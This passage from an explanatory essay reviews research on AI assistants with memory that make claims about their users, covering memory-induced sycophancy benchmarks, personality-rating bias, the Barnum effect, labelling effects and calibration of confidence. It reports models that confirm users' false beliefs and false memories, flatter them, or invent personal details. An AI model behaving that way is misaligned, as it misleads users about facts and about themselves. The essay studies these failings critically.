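Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, found the same with plain facts. Adding a user's mistaken belief before a neutral question cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56% to 40%. The benchmark's five tasks test whether a model treats memory as proof, applies a preference where it doesn't belong, lets a preference override evidence, follows an outdated preference, or makes good use of a valid one. For example, a model shouldn't rank a user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. Like *Recalling Too Well*, the benchmark scores answers and decisions, not statements about the user. But a model that accepts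 "the Great Wall is visible from space" because a user once said so would probably also accept the user's claim that "I'm the only one here who cares."

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, compared models with and without memory on 1,700 test items about 20 users. Memory lowered the overall scores by 26% to 61%, but about three-quarters of the items test for irrelevant personal remarks and repetition. Two smaller sets are more relevant here:

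- In 100 moral and social dilemmas, the model should not automatically take the user's side. GPT-4o mini scored 83 out of 100 without memory and between 43 and 51 with it.
- In 200 questions, the user refers to something plausible that never happened, and the model should not confirm it. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 68 to between 22 and 27. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 without memory, and 14 to 17 with it.

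The false memories directly test how models handle claims about the user. If Ruth asked, "Remember how I backed down over the rota?", an assistant that performed like these models would probably agree that she had.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median sycophancy failure rate of 97% across 18 models. The researchers searched for and kept combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so we can infer little from this rate about ordinary use. Models did worst when an answer could validate the user's identity.

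Memory can distort a model's judgment without making it flatter anyone. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models two versions of each user, one with money and connections and one without, and then a test about other people's emotions. In one question, Kevin gets an unexpected promotion, and the right answer is that he feels joy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged user and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. The test had 33 questions after the researchers removed doubtful ones, so the difference between the two kinds of user is less than one question. The drop from having any profile is more striking, since nothing about the user affects how Kevin feels. The study also tested advice, but not claims about the user.

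Personalising an assistant's answers doesn't always make them less independent of the user's views. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation increased emotional validation in every setting tested. It made models less likely to accept the user's framing when giving personal advice and more likely to accept it in debates, but made little difference when they judged moral conflicts. An assistant that remembers Ruth might therefore sound kinder and still disagree with her.

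### Are personality ratings too kind?

Most of the accuracy figures for character are correlations, which wouldn't change if an assistant described everyone too kindly by the same amount. This bias could still mislead many users. If an assistant rated everyone half a standard deviation too low on neuroticism, and its ratings otherwise followed the same bell curve as a questionnaire's, it would describe only 31% of people as more anxious than average, instead of 50%.

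The claim that ChatGPT has such a bias goes back to its first months. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) found it in the Czech letter-writing experiment mentioned earlier, using the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When people rated themselves high in neuroticism, the model recognised it in only 6% to 31% of their letters, depending on the wording of the prompt. Two human raters recognised it in 60% and 41%. When people called themselves introverted, GPT-3.5 recognised it in at most 8% of their letters, and the raters in 34% and 19%. The raters read the same letters, so the writers' good manners can't explain the difference.

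Derner and colleagues reported a "positivity bias" on all five traits, but their averages clearly support this only for extraversion, which GPT-3.5 overrated with all four versions of the prompt. Its average rating for agreeableness was almost the same as the average self-rating, and it underrated openness with three of the four versions. On most measures, its ratings were also closer to the self-ratings than the human raters' were. This conflicts with the account of the Czech letters in Di Cursi and colleagues' review. Ratings that stay near the average do better on such measures, and GPT-3.5's ratings varied less than people's on most traits.

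Results from newer tests are mixed. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred traits from users' stated preferences. It recognised every high score but only 0% to 40% of low ones, and was right 54.5% of the time overall. When it judged abstract choices instead of a user's preferences, it was right 85.7% of the time. *PACIFIC* attributes the pattern to training that makes models avoid unflattering descriptions. But a high neuroticism score isn't flattering, so a simpler habit of answering "high" would explain the pattern at least as well.

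*Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) found that models overrated people's conscientiousness and underrated their neuroticism. Those errors are flattering, but the models also underrated people's openness and agreeableness, which is unflattering. The small Tartu study by Matšenas and colleagues found no clear bias in Gemini's ratings of either conscientiousness or neuroticism.

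The direction of the error thus depends on the trait and the method, so these results don't support a standard correction, such as adding a point to every neuroticism rating. The results also come from numerical scales, whereas an assistant answering Ruth in prose can choose which traits to mention. It could flatter her with accurate statements by leaving out her unflattering traits.

### Asking for the brutal version

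Users who distrust compliments sometimes ask for a "roast" or a "brutally honest" portrait. This is sensible, because an assistant that has good evidence of a fault but has learned not to mention it may do so when given permission to criticise.

But a request for criticism also shows the model which answer would please the user, and a model that only tries to please will then be harsh. From the same three softened messages, one prompt could produce "You're a natural diplomat" and another "You're a coward who hides behind politeness". Both go equally far beyond the evidence. Asking for five flaws makes this worse, because the assistant has to list five whether or not its memory contains evidence of them. In MirageBench, models made up the most about users when the task required personal details that the models didn't have.

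Harshness can also lower the amount of evidence an assistant needs before it mentions a fault. Suppose 40 of 100 users avoid conflict. Asked politely, an assistant tells 6 of those 40 and 4 of the other 60 that they do, so it is right about 6 of the 10 people it tells. Asked to be brutal, it tells 36 of the 40 and 48 of the 60. It now finds nearly everyone who avoids conflict, but it is right about only 36 of the 84 people it tells, or 43%, which is only slightly above the 40% of all users who avoid conflict. Its ability to tell the two groups apart has hardly changed.

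Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to criticism, and with 14.0% from users who invited it. This suggests that asking for criticism helps, but the two groups of messages also differed in wording and claims. The measure also counts only inappropriate agreement. No claim in the test set was labelled "valid", so a model that disagreed with everybody would have scored very well.

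A better test would change the memory and keep the request. If a tester replaced Ruth's chats with Omar's, asked for the same brutal portrait and got the same flaws, the flaws would have come from the request. If the flaws changed, the portrait would at least depend on the person, and the tester could then ask people who know Ruth whether hers was accurate.

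## Why do such claims feel true, and what do they do to people?

Most people check a description of themselves by asking whether it sounds right. If Ruth's assistant tells her, "You're considerate, but you put off difficult conversations", she may remember putting off a call to her landlord and agree. Her agreement isn't strong evidence that the description is accurate, because people also accept many descriptions that weren't written about them.

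### One sketch for thirty-nine students

In a classroom experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, and a week later each received a character sketch with their own name on it. They rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch described them. Only one student gave the test less than 4, and the sketches averaged about 4.3. Forer then revealed that all 39 sketches were identical and that he had taken most of the statements from an astrology book.

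One statement described the students as sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Fleeson found that this is true of nearly everybody, so the students were right to accept it. But they also concluded that the test worked, a mistake Forer called the fallacy of personal validation.

The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test* describes a 2025 paper by Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin, who repeated the exercise between 2017 and 2022 with 2,269 students taking a course on psychological testing. The students responded online to 30 statements such as "I tend to procrastinate" and rated 20 "life dreams" such as winning the lottery. Their teachers told them that the test was validated and state-of-the-art, but nobody scored their answers. On average, the students rated the test's effectiveness at 3.59 out of 5, and 77% said they would use it in their professional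 work.

The article also reports that 85% of the students rated the test 4 or higher. That hardly fits the average, because the other 15% would then have to average below 1.3. The 85% may refer to a lower cut-off, but the average alone shows that most students trusted a test that had measured nothing.

According to Nantes Université, the effect is greater when people believe the description is unique to them, when they trust whoever provides it, and when praise outweighs criticism. An assistant with memory easily meets these conditions. Ruth knows it has eight months of her chats, so she has good reason to think it wrote the portrait for her alone.

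It can also put a general statement next to a specific one. "You work nights, and you're harder on yourself than people realise" starts with a fact from the log, and Ruth may believe the second half because the first is right. The ChatGPT answer that Willison compared to a horoscope worked the same way.

### Invented predictions about investing

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people believe predictions that seem to come from AI. The 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality, played a simulated investment game, and then read predictions about their future investing. One prediction supposedly came from an AI system, one from astrology and one from personality psychology. The researchers had invented all the predictions and randomly assigned each participant favourable or unfavourable ones.

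Participants rated the predictions on 7-point scales with a midpoint of 4. In the analysis's baseline group, women with a bachelor's degree who had received favourable predictions, the AI predictions scored 5.10 for validity. Predictions from personality psychology scored about the same, and those from astrology scored 0.66 points lower. People rated the AI predictions as slightly more personal than valid, although the researchers had not based those predictions on how anyone played.

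Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the invented predictions convincing, but this conclusion holds mainly for the pleasant ones. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, which would put the baseline group's rating of them at 3.91, just below the midpoint.

People who believed more in the paranormal rated the AI predictions as more valid, and so did people with a better opinion of AI. In both cases, a difference of one standard deviation went with a validity rating about 0.4 points higher. People more interested in investing also gave higher ratings, while more conscientious people gave lower ones. The researchers measured analytical thinking with trick questions and a questionnaire. More analytical participants rated the predictions as slightly more valid, not less, though that could be due to chance.

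People who rated the AI predictions higher also tended to rate the astrological ones higher. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of "rational superstition", a belief in AI based more on intuition than on critical thought. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people give high marks to everything. Each participant also received either all favourable or all unfavourable predictions, which would shift their ratings of both kinds in the same direction. The controls listed for this analysis don't include that difference.

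### Picking your own portrait from a line-up

Ruth may rate her portrait 4 out of 5 because it describes her in particular, because it says things that are true of everyone, or because it compliments her. A better test would show her five portraits, one about her and four about other people, and ask her to pick her own. General statements wouldn't help her choose, because all five portraits would contain them. Compliments wouldn't help either, as long as the portraits were equally flattering. The tester could also compare the results with chance, since one person in five would pick correctly by guessing.

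*Science versus the stars* (2008) shows that people can rate a profile of themselves as accurate even when they can't tell it from a bogus one. Fifty-two college students tried to pick out their own astrological profile from a bogus one, then did the same with profiles based on a Big Five questionnaire. They recognised their questionnaire profiles more often than chance, but not their astrological ones. Their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of profile.

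With only 52 people choosing between two options, about 34 have to choose correctly before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A profile that 60% of people could recognise would usually fail such a test. The students' success with the questionnaire profiles is also limited evidence, because those profiles restated the students' answers. To pick the right one, students only had to recognise their opinion of themselves, which could be mistaken.

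An assistant's portrait needs more preparation, because Ruth would recognize hers at once if it mentioned night shifts. The tester would have to remove such facts and mix her portrait with those of other nurses, so that she could identify hers only by its judgments of her character.

In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), a language model wrote life stories based on the personality profiles of 290 people, and other models tried to match masked versions of the stories to the profiles, choosing from five options each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were right about 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash was right 95% of the time, but it had also prepared the masked versions. The stories preserved information from the profiles, but that doesn't show that the 290 people would have recognised themselves.

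Nobody appears to have published a test in which people pick out the portrait their own assistant wrote. A simpler test would show each user two unlabeled portraits, their own and a stranger's, and ask for a rating of each. If users rated their own portrait 4.4 out of 5 and the stranger's 4.2, nearly all of the high rating would come from what the two portraits had in common.

### How much agreement and denial prove

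Without such a test, an assistant can judge a claim only by the user's reaction. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that users accept 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, users would accept 160, of which 90 would be true. A user's agreement would therefore raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to only about 56%.

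A rejection would be more informative. Users would reject 10 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones, so a rejected claim would have a 0.25 probability of being true. The values vary with the kind of claim, as in the table below. The acceptance rates are again illustrative, and every claim starts with a 0.50 probability of being true.

| Kind of claim | Users accept it if true | Users accept it if false | Probability after agreement | Probability after denial |
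|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and general ("You're a loyal friend") | 90% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Unflattering ("You hold grudges") | 50% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| About private feelings ("You worry at night") | 90% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| About the impression made on others ("You talk over people") | 60% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.44 |

If people seldom admit to faults they don't have, Ruth's agreement that she holds grudges is strong evidence that she does. A denial would be weaker evidence, because people often deny faults they do have. She knows better than anyone whether she worries at night, so a denial should nearly settle that question. She may never have noticed that she talks over people, so her answer about that is weak evidence either way. Vazire's finding that who judges a person best depends on the trait supports treating these cases differently.

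When a user denies a claim about their character, an assistant should not treat the denial as confirmation, the way people do when they reply "You would say that." A denial supports the claim only if people with the trait deny it more often than people without it. For "You avoid conflict", the opposite seems more likely, since someone who avoids conflict may agree just to prevent an argument.

The same uncertainty affects studies in which users rate what a system has inferred about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew inferences from people's exported ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77.2% of them accurate. If a share *t* of the inferences was true, and people accept 90% of true inferences and 70% of false ones, the share they accept is

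0.9*t* + 0.7(1 − *t*).

Setting this equal to 0.772 gives a *t* of 0.36, so only about a third of the inferences would be true. If people accept 30% of false inferences instead of 70%, the same ratings imply that 79% were true. To find out which acceptance rate is closer to the real one, the researchers would have had to mix in inferences about other people and count how many the participants accepted.

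Participants who rejected an inference could often explain why. One had pasted in a job description, and the tool had taken a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another objected that the tool had treated a single request as a habit. Such explanations are more useful than a simple "no" because anyone can check them against the log.

### Feeling known

A portrait that sounds right can also make people feel known, which they value in other relationships. *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* (Schroeder and Fishbach, 2023) compared people's belief that the other person knows them with their belief that they know the other person. In one study, 406 people rated how accurately a parent or sibling knew their moods, goals and preferences. They then rated how accurately they knew the same things about that relative, and how good, close and warm the relationship was.

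Feeling known predicted satisfaction better than feeling that one knows the relative, with standardised coefficients of 0.59 and 0.18. If two people feel they know their relatives equally well, but one feels better known by one standard deviation, that person will on average be 0.59 standard deviations more satisfied. Among 100 people with romantic partners, the coefficients were 0.64 and 0.03.

These results don't show what causes what, since people who are happy in a relationship may assume that the other person understands them. Two further studies tested causes, but they used imagined encounters, such as discovering at a party that a friend doesn't know your name. In another study, feeling known was not the stronger predictor in relationships where people received little support. Schroeder and Fishbach suggest that people value being known partly because someone has to know them to support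 them.

These results don't show whether the relative was right about the person. Schroeder and Fishbach chose to study beliefs because earlier research had found that feeling known predicts satisfaction better than actually being known does, and that the two often don't go together. Participants also believed, on average, that they knew their relatives better than their relatives knew them, which can't be true of both members of a pair.

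The psychologist Harry Reis describes a broader feeling called perceived responsiveness, the belief that another person understands, values and cares about you. It too depends on the impression a person forms, and an assistant could create that impression with very little knowledge. It could use a note about night shifts to write, "That must have been hard after three nights in a row", and Ruth might feel understood even if the assistant had completely misjudged her character.

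William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people also want others to confirm the view they already have of themselves. In experiments that Schroeder and Fishbach review, people with a low opinion of themselves preferred partners who judged them unfavourably to partners who thought well of them. If Omar believes he is hopeless with people, an assistant that says so may seem more perceptive to him than one that disagrees, whichever is right. The theory also fits the investing experiment, where people preferred good news, if most participants already thought well of themselves.

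*Rewriting the Self* (2026) found a related conflict when AI rewrote people's thoughts in more constructive terms (cognitive reframing). On 5-point scales, participants felt that the new text was 1.29 points less true to who they were now, but 0.61 points truer to who they wanted to be. They edited it to suit their present feelings, for example by softening language that was too positive. An assistant that aimed only to please might therefore do better to repeat people's opinions of themselves than to praise them.

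Memory makes an assistant seem to know its user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had summaries of the earlier sessions, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had no personal information. Participants rated the version with memory 0.67 standard deviations higher than the third version for knowing them and adapting to them, and the version with the questionnaire 0.79 higher.

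But they didn't feel any closer to the personalised versions. Closeness increased over the five days at about the same rate in all three groups. Personalisation also made no difference to participants' self-efficacy, their confidence that they can handle the challenges they face. Five days of conversations on set topics may not be enough to reveal effects that eight months of ordinary use would have. Nobody tested whether the chatbot was right about the participants.

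After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the most likely cause is its instructions to personalise its answers. As the days passed, people revealed personal information slightly faster to the version with memory than to the version without any. If Ruth responds the same way, her assistant will collect more evidence about her because she feels known, whether or not its first judgments were correct.

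By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Those in the group with memory and the group without personalisation had also become less comfortable asking other people than they were at the start. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so this change could have had another cause, such as answering the same questions twice.

### When a label changes the person

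Telling people what they are like can change how they see themselves. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* recounts a classic experiment with people who had just given to charity. Those who were then called "charitable" were more likely to give again.

In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) tested whether an advertisement can act as a label of this kind without stating one. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of their experiments, in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes. All of them then saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant offering "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertiser had chosen them because of their browsing, told others that it was because of characteristics such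 as age and gender, and gave the rest no reason.

Students in the browsing group were more likely to say the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to want a discount voucher for the restaurant. In another experiment, people who thought their behaviour had prompted an advertisement for a green product saw themselves as greener and were more willing to donate to an environmental charity. An assistant's description of a user could well have a stronger effect, because it states the trait outright and draws on months of the user's own words.

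Advertisements for outdoor products did not change how people saw themselves if they had no interest in the outdoors. Summers and colleagues concluded, in their article for The Conversation, that targeting has to be accurate to work. But the restaurant experiment supports only the weaker claim that people must find the label plausible, because every student saw the same advertisement, whatever their taste in food. A label that exaggerates a slight tendency could still seem plausible, and three softened messages might be enough to make "You avoid conflict" plausible to Ruth.

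Unflattering labels may also temporarily change how people see themselves. *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, an experiment with unfavourable targeted advertisements, found some support for this effect and no evidence that it depended on people's self-esteem.

People may even defer to software about their own feelings. In a survey of 188 people for *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), many expected systems that track stress and emotion to measure their emotional experiences objectively. If Ruth felt calm and her assistant told her she was anxious, she might doubt the feeling instead of the assistant, although her word should count most when the subject is her own feelings.

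An assistant's claim about a user can become true because the assistant made it. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth in November that she avoids conflict. She starts to think of herself that way, and in January she accepts an unfair rota that she would once have challenged. If this continues, the claim may be true by the summer, but that would not show that the assistant was right in November or that it had good evidence.

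Anyone who tests such claims has to allow for the possibility that hearing a claim may change the user. Say an assistant tells 200 users that they avoid conflict, and 80 of them do. A year later, 100 of them do. A tester who checks only then will conclude that the assistant was right about 50% of the users, although it was right about only 40% when it made the claim. One solution is to measure the trait before the users hear the claim. Another is to withhold the claim from a random half of the users and see how many of them change anyway.

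A claim can also become false because the person hears it. Someone who is told that they put things off may decide to stop, and anyone who checks the claim later would then count it as a mistake, even though it was correct when it was made.

There is little evidence about how often either happens with assistants. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis that also analyses the investing experiment, proposes a study of whether AI predictions about people's investing are self-fulfilling. The advertising experiments measured only self-image and a few choices, such as whether students wanted a voucher for a sophisticated restaurant, so they don't show that anyone's tastes changed for good.

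### Which inferences users accept

Even an accurate inference may be unwelcome. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants explored what the tool had inferred about them and could trace each inference back to their own messages. Each participant then rated about 12 inferences. They chose half of these because the inferences stood out to them, and the tool chose the other half from those it had scored as most sensitive.

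The participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. One compared the tool to a journal that showed patterns they would have missed in the raw logs. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. An inference about persevering through caregiving and difficult coursework upset one participant because it brought back memories of that time.

Surprise strongly affected how comfortable people felt. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, 3.17 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.82, the highest, for those they found neither. When an intrusive inference surprised people, they objected more to the system's ability to make it than to its content.

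Participants were uncomfortable with somewhat more inferences they rated inaccurate (22) than accurate (15). The 15 accurate ones tended to concern subjects such as emotional difficulties, gender identity and unpublished research. Participants also thought that 23 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate were not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

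These 18 people were probably more relaxed about inferences than most users. Fifteen used language models every day, and all had agreed to let a research tool analyse their chat histories. They also saw the evidence behind each inference, which an assistant's answer to "What am I like?" may not include.

Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return. One, for example, considered help with writing emails worth the loss of privacy. They generally felt they had not agreed to such an exchange with advertisers or outside apps.

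## How should an assistant weigh and word what it says?

A user's agreement is weak evidence that a description is true, so an assistant's developers need another way to measure how reliable its confidence is. They can have it state its confidence in every claim as a number, then check the claims and count how often it was right. The results can guide what the assistant tells Ruth and how it phrases its claims.

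### Scoring an assistant's confidence

The assistant gives each claim a probability of being true before any user has reacted to it. Testers then check each claim against suitable evidence, such as a staff rota for Ruth's shifts, friends' ratings for how she handles disagreements, or a statistics test she takes without help. They group the claims by kind and stated probability, and compare that probability with the share of claims in each group that turned out to be true.

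The Brier score combines the results into one number. For *n* claims it is

(1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the stated probability of a claim, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the assistant makes four claims about Ruth, and her diary settles all of them.

| Claim | Stated probability | True? | Squared error |
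|---|---|---|---|
| "You work nights." | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| "You have an exam in January." | 0.90 | Yes | 0.01 |
| "You softened that message because you felt sorry for Dawn." | 0.60 | Yes | 0.16 |
| "You put off calling your landlord because you feared a row." | 0.80 | No | 0.64 |

The errors add up to 0.8125, which gives a Brier score of 0.20. Nearly four-fifths of that comes from the one confident mistake.

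An assistant can't expect to improve its score by overstating or understating its confidence, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models' confidence in their answers, points out. If a claim has a probability *q* of being true and the assistant states *p*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right disappears when *p* equals *q*. The second stays the same whatever probability the assistant states, and it is largest for claims that are equally likely to be true or false. A Brier score therefore depends on how hard the claims were, and it means little without a baseline.

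*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) applied the Brier score to claims about real people. Its system read the last 200 emails of each of 18 people and wrote statements about them, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. The participants judged 76% of the statements accurate, and the Brier score was 0.17. The paper calls this well calibrated, but giving every statement a 76% chance of being accurate would have scored 0.18. In a second trial, the system watched five people's screens for five days. They judged 79% of the statements accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than answering 50% every time.

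Most of the error in both trials came from underconfidence, which does less harm than overconfidence, but these scores don't show that the system could distinguish its true statements from its false ones. The participants were also the only judges, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

### Why easy facts can't vouch for motives

The screen study mixed very different kinds of statements. One said that a participant worked for a certain company, and another said that the same participant was unhappy there. People readily accepted the plain facts and noticed that the system was more confident about them. As in the earlier example of 1,000 checked statements, an average over both kinds can hide overconfidence and poor accuracy about motives.

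Suppose an assistant makes 80 claims about facts that users have told it, and 20 about their motives.

| Claims | Number | Stated probability | True | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | 80 | 95% | 76 | 0.05 |
| Motives | 20 | 80% | 10 | 0.34 |
| All | 100 | 92% on average | 86 | 0.11 |

Only half of the assistant's claims about motives are true, and the Brier score for those claims is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. The overall figures make it look only slightly overconfident, with an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 86%. If it made 1,000 claims about facts as accurately as it does now, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 6 percentage points to 0.6, but its claims about motives would be as bad as before.

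A separate test of motives needs enough claims to give a precise result. If half the claims are true, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 claims and about 10 with 100.

### Moving a reading towards the average

Suppose the assistant rates Ruth's anxiety 1.5 standard deviations above average, higher than about 93% of people. An extreme rating usually partly reflects error, so more people with that rating are overrated than underrated. The best estimate of Ruth's anxiety is therefore closer to the average. If the ratings correlate with the trait at 0.4, and both follow bell curves, the estimate is 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 standard deviations above average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

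Ruth's real position could still be well above or below 0.6, because the remaining error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92. Her estimate is above average by 0.6/0.92, or about 0.65, of these deviations, so the chance that she is above average is about 74%. The most anxious tenth of people are at least 1.28 standard deviations above average, and the chance that she is one of them is about 23%.

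The same rating deserves different sentences depending on how accurate the assistant's ratings are.

| Correlation | Best estimate | Above average | Top tenth | What the assistant could say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 56% | 13% | "I can't tell from our chats how anxious you are." |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 62% | 16% | "There are slight signs that you're more anxious than most people, but I could easily be wrong." |
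| 0.4 | 0.60 | 74% | 23% | "I'd put the chance that you're more anxious than most people at about three in four." |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 87% | 32% | "You're probably more anxious than most people, but I can't tell whether you're very anxious." |

If "You're a very anxious person" means Ruth is in the top tenth for anxiety, at a correlation of 0.4 the statement would be false for 77 of every 100 people with her rating.

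A correlation of 0.4 is probably too high for ordinary chats, since Peters and colleagues found an average of only 0.11 for GPT-4 as a plain assistant. Narrow claims, such as telling a user "You find fault with people", can be even harder to get right. In one of the interview studies by Zhu and colleagues, models predicted people's answers to single questionnaire items. For "tends to find fault with others", Llama's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.17 and DeepSeek's at -0.06.

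Shrinkage also requires a correlation measured in chats like Ruth's, with the model she is using. It corrects only for random error, so if the assistant rates everyone one point too anxious, its makers have to subtract that point before applying shrinkage.

### When a claim is worth the risk

A probability doesn't settle whether to speak, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a true claim brings the user a benefit *b*, a false one does harm *c*, and silence does neither. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, speaking brings an average benefit of *pb* and an average harm of (1 − *p*)*c*. It is worthwhile only if

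*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Say Ruth asks what she might like for Christmas, and the assistant suggests a book of mathematical puzzles because she seems to enjoy the subject. A right guess gives her a good idea for a present, which we can score as a gain of 4, and a wrong one wastes a few seconds, a loss of 1. The threshold for making the suggestion is therefore a 20% chance of being right.

Now suppose the assistant is considering telling her "You're depressed." If that is true, the remark might lead her to get help, a benefit of 5. If it is false, the remark could frighten her or change how she sees herself, a harm of 20. The threshold is therefore 80%. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, only about 34% of the people whom a program would flag from their chats had high depression scores, so such a flag would be far too weak to support the remark.

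But silence can do harm too, if Ruth is depressed and goes without help. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* includes this in its rule for when software should interrupt someone, which it takes from earlier work by Horvitz. If staying silent about something true costs *d*, speaking is worthwhile when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than −*pd*, which gives

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c* + *d*).

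If *d* is 20, the threshold for "You're depressed" falls to 44%, still above 34%. A gentler remark lowers the threshold more. "If you've felt low for more than a couple of weeks, it's worth telling your GP" does little harm to someone who feels fine. If that harm is 2, and the remark does as much good as the blunt version when Ruth is depressed, the threshold is 7%. The assistant could reasonably give this advice on evidence far too weak to support a diagnosis.

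All these values are invented, and somebody has to choose the real ones. The screen-watching system had a language model estimate the benefits and drawbacks of its suggestions. Too many still got through, so its designers limited it to one a minute. A model that tends to please would probably also underestimate the harm of a false compliment. Ruth may enjoy hearing that she has a gift for mathematics, and any harm comes later, if she gives up a promotion for a degree that doesn't suit her.

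### Labels, links and dates

The rule needs an honest probability, and an assistant can't produce one if its memory stores guesses and facts in the same form. The simplest remedy is to label each note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI systems keep track of their evidence, recommends separating raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions, and linking each item to what produced it. The labels could come from the scale Dash and colleagues used to audit ChatGPT's notes, which runs from "directly stated" to "unsupported or contradicted". On that scale, the note "User prefers to avoid conflict with colleagues" would count as weakly supported.

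A model shouldn't be the only judge of how to label a note it wrote, because Sun and colleagues found that how much a model admits to guessing is a poor guide to how much it guesses. Labels also need software to enforce them. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) found in tests that some models reliably followed labels showing which memories to trust, while another often ignored them.

A label is more useful with a link to the passage behind it. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues used such links to see whether the tool had misread something or made it up, and to decide what to correct. For example, the tool listed acting as an interest of one participant, but the source was a brainstorming session for a course on acting for business. The study didn't include a version without links, so it can't show how many more mistakes people caught because of them.

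Links show which messages a claim came from, but not whether it follows from them. An assistant that tells Ruth "You avoid conflict" could link to three real messages she asked it to soften and still be inferring too much from them.

Dates let the assistant discount old evidence. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a memory that passes each fact to the answering model with its source and any clues about time. The screen-watching system goes further by giving every statement its own rate of decay, so "User is eating ice cream" loses weight much sooner than "User is a Ph.D. student". This makes sense, but there is little evidence so far on how much labels or dates improve judgments of character.

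### Searching for evidence against a claim

There is better evidence for checking old notes before settling on a new claim. The full version of the email-reading system searched its earlier statements for any that might support or contradict the new one, then revised its confidence. Another version could revise its confidence but not search, and was given only the most recent statements. Searching reduced the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.17 but raised accuracy only from 73% to 76%, so it mainly improved the system's confidence estimates.

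That system looked for related statements of any kind, while an assistant judging Ruth should look for evidence against its judgment. Searching her chats for "conflict" would mostly bring back the softened messages. It would do better to search for things that someone who doesn't avoid conflict might do, such as complain, refuse a request or challenge a decision. That search would have a good chance of finding the August argument with her ward manager.

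An assistant should also say when it has searched and found nothing, because finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. Ruth may have had twenty arguments on the ward without mentioning any of them.

### Asking, or saying nothing

If the search doesn't settle the matter, the assistant can ask. Dey, Das and colleagues studied how people want an assistant to treat a remembered preference in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). Annotators working in five languages chose between replies in 500 dialogues. When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, they chose replies that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When the evidence was unclear, they chose such replies only 9% of the time, and 82% of the time they chose replies that asked for information, checked whether the preference still held, or offered options.

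Eight language models, however, mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of their replies when the evidence was unclear. Yet when the models had to choose from four replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time. They also used the right approach on 95% of turns when told which one to use. Neither instructions explaining all the approaches nor worked examples consistently helped, but training on people's choices helped somewhat. A company therefore can't count on an instruction such as "ask when unsure" to work.

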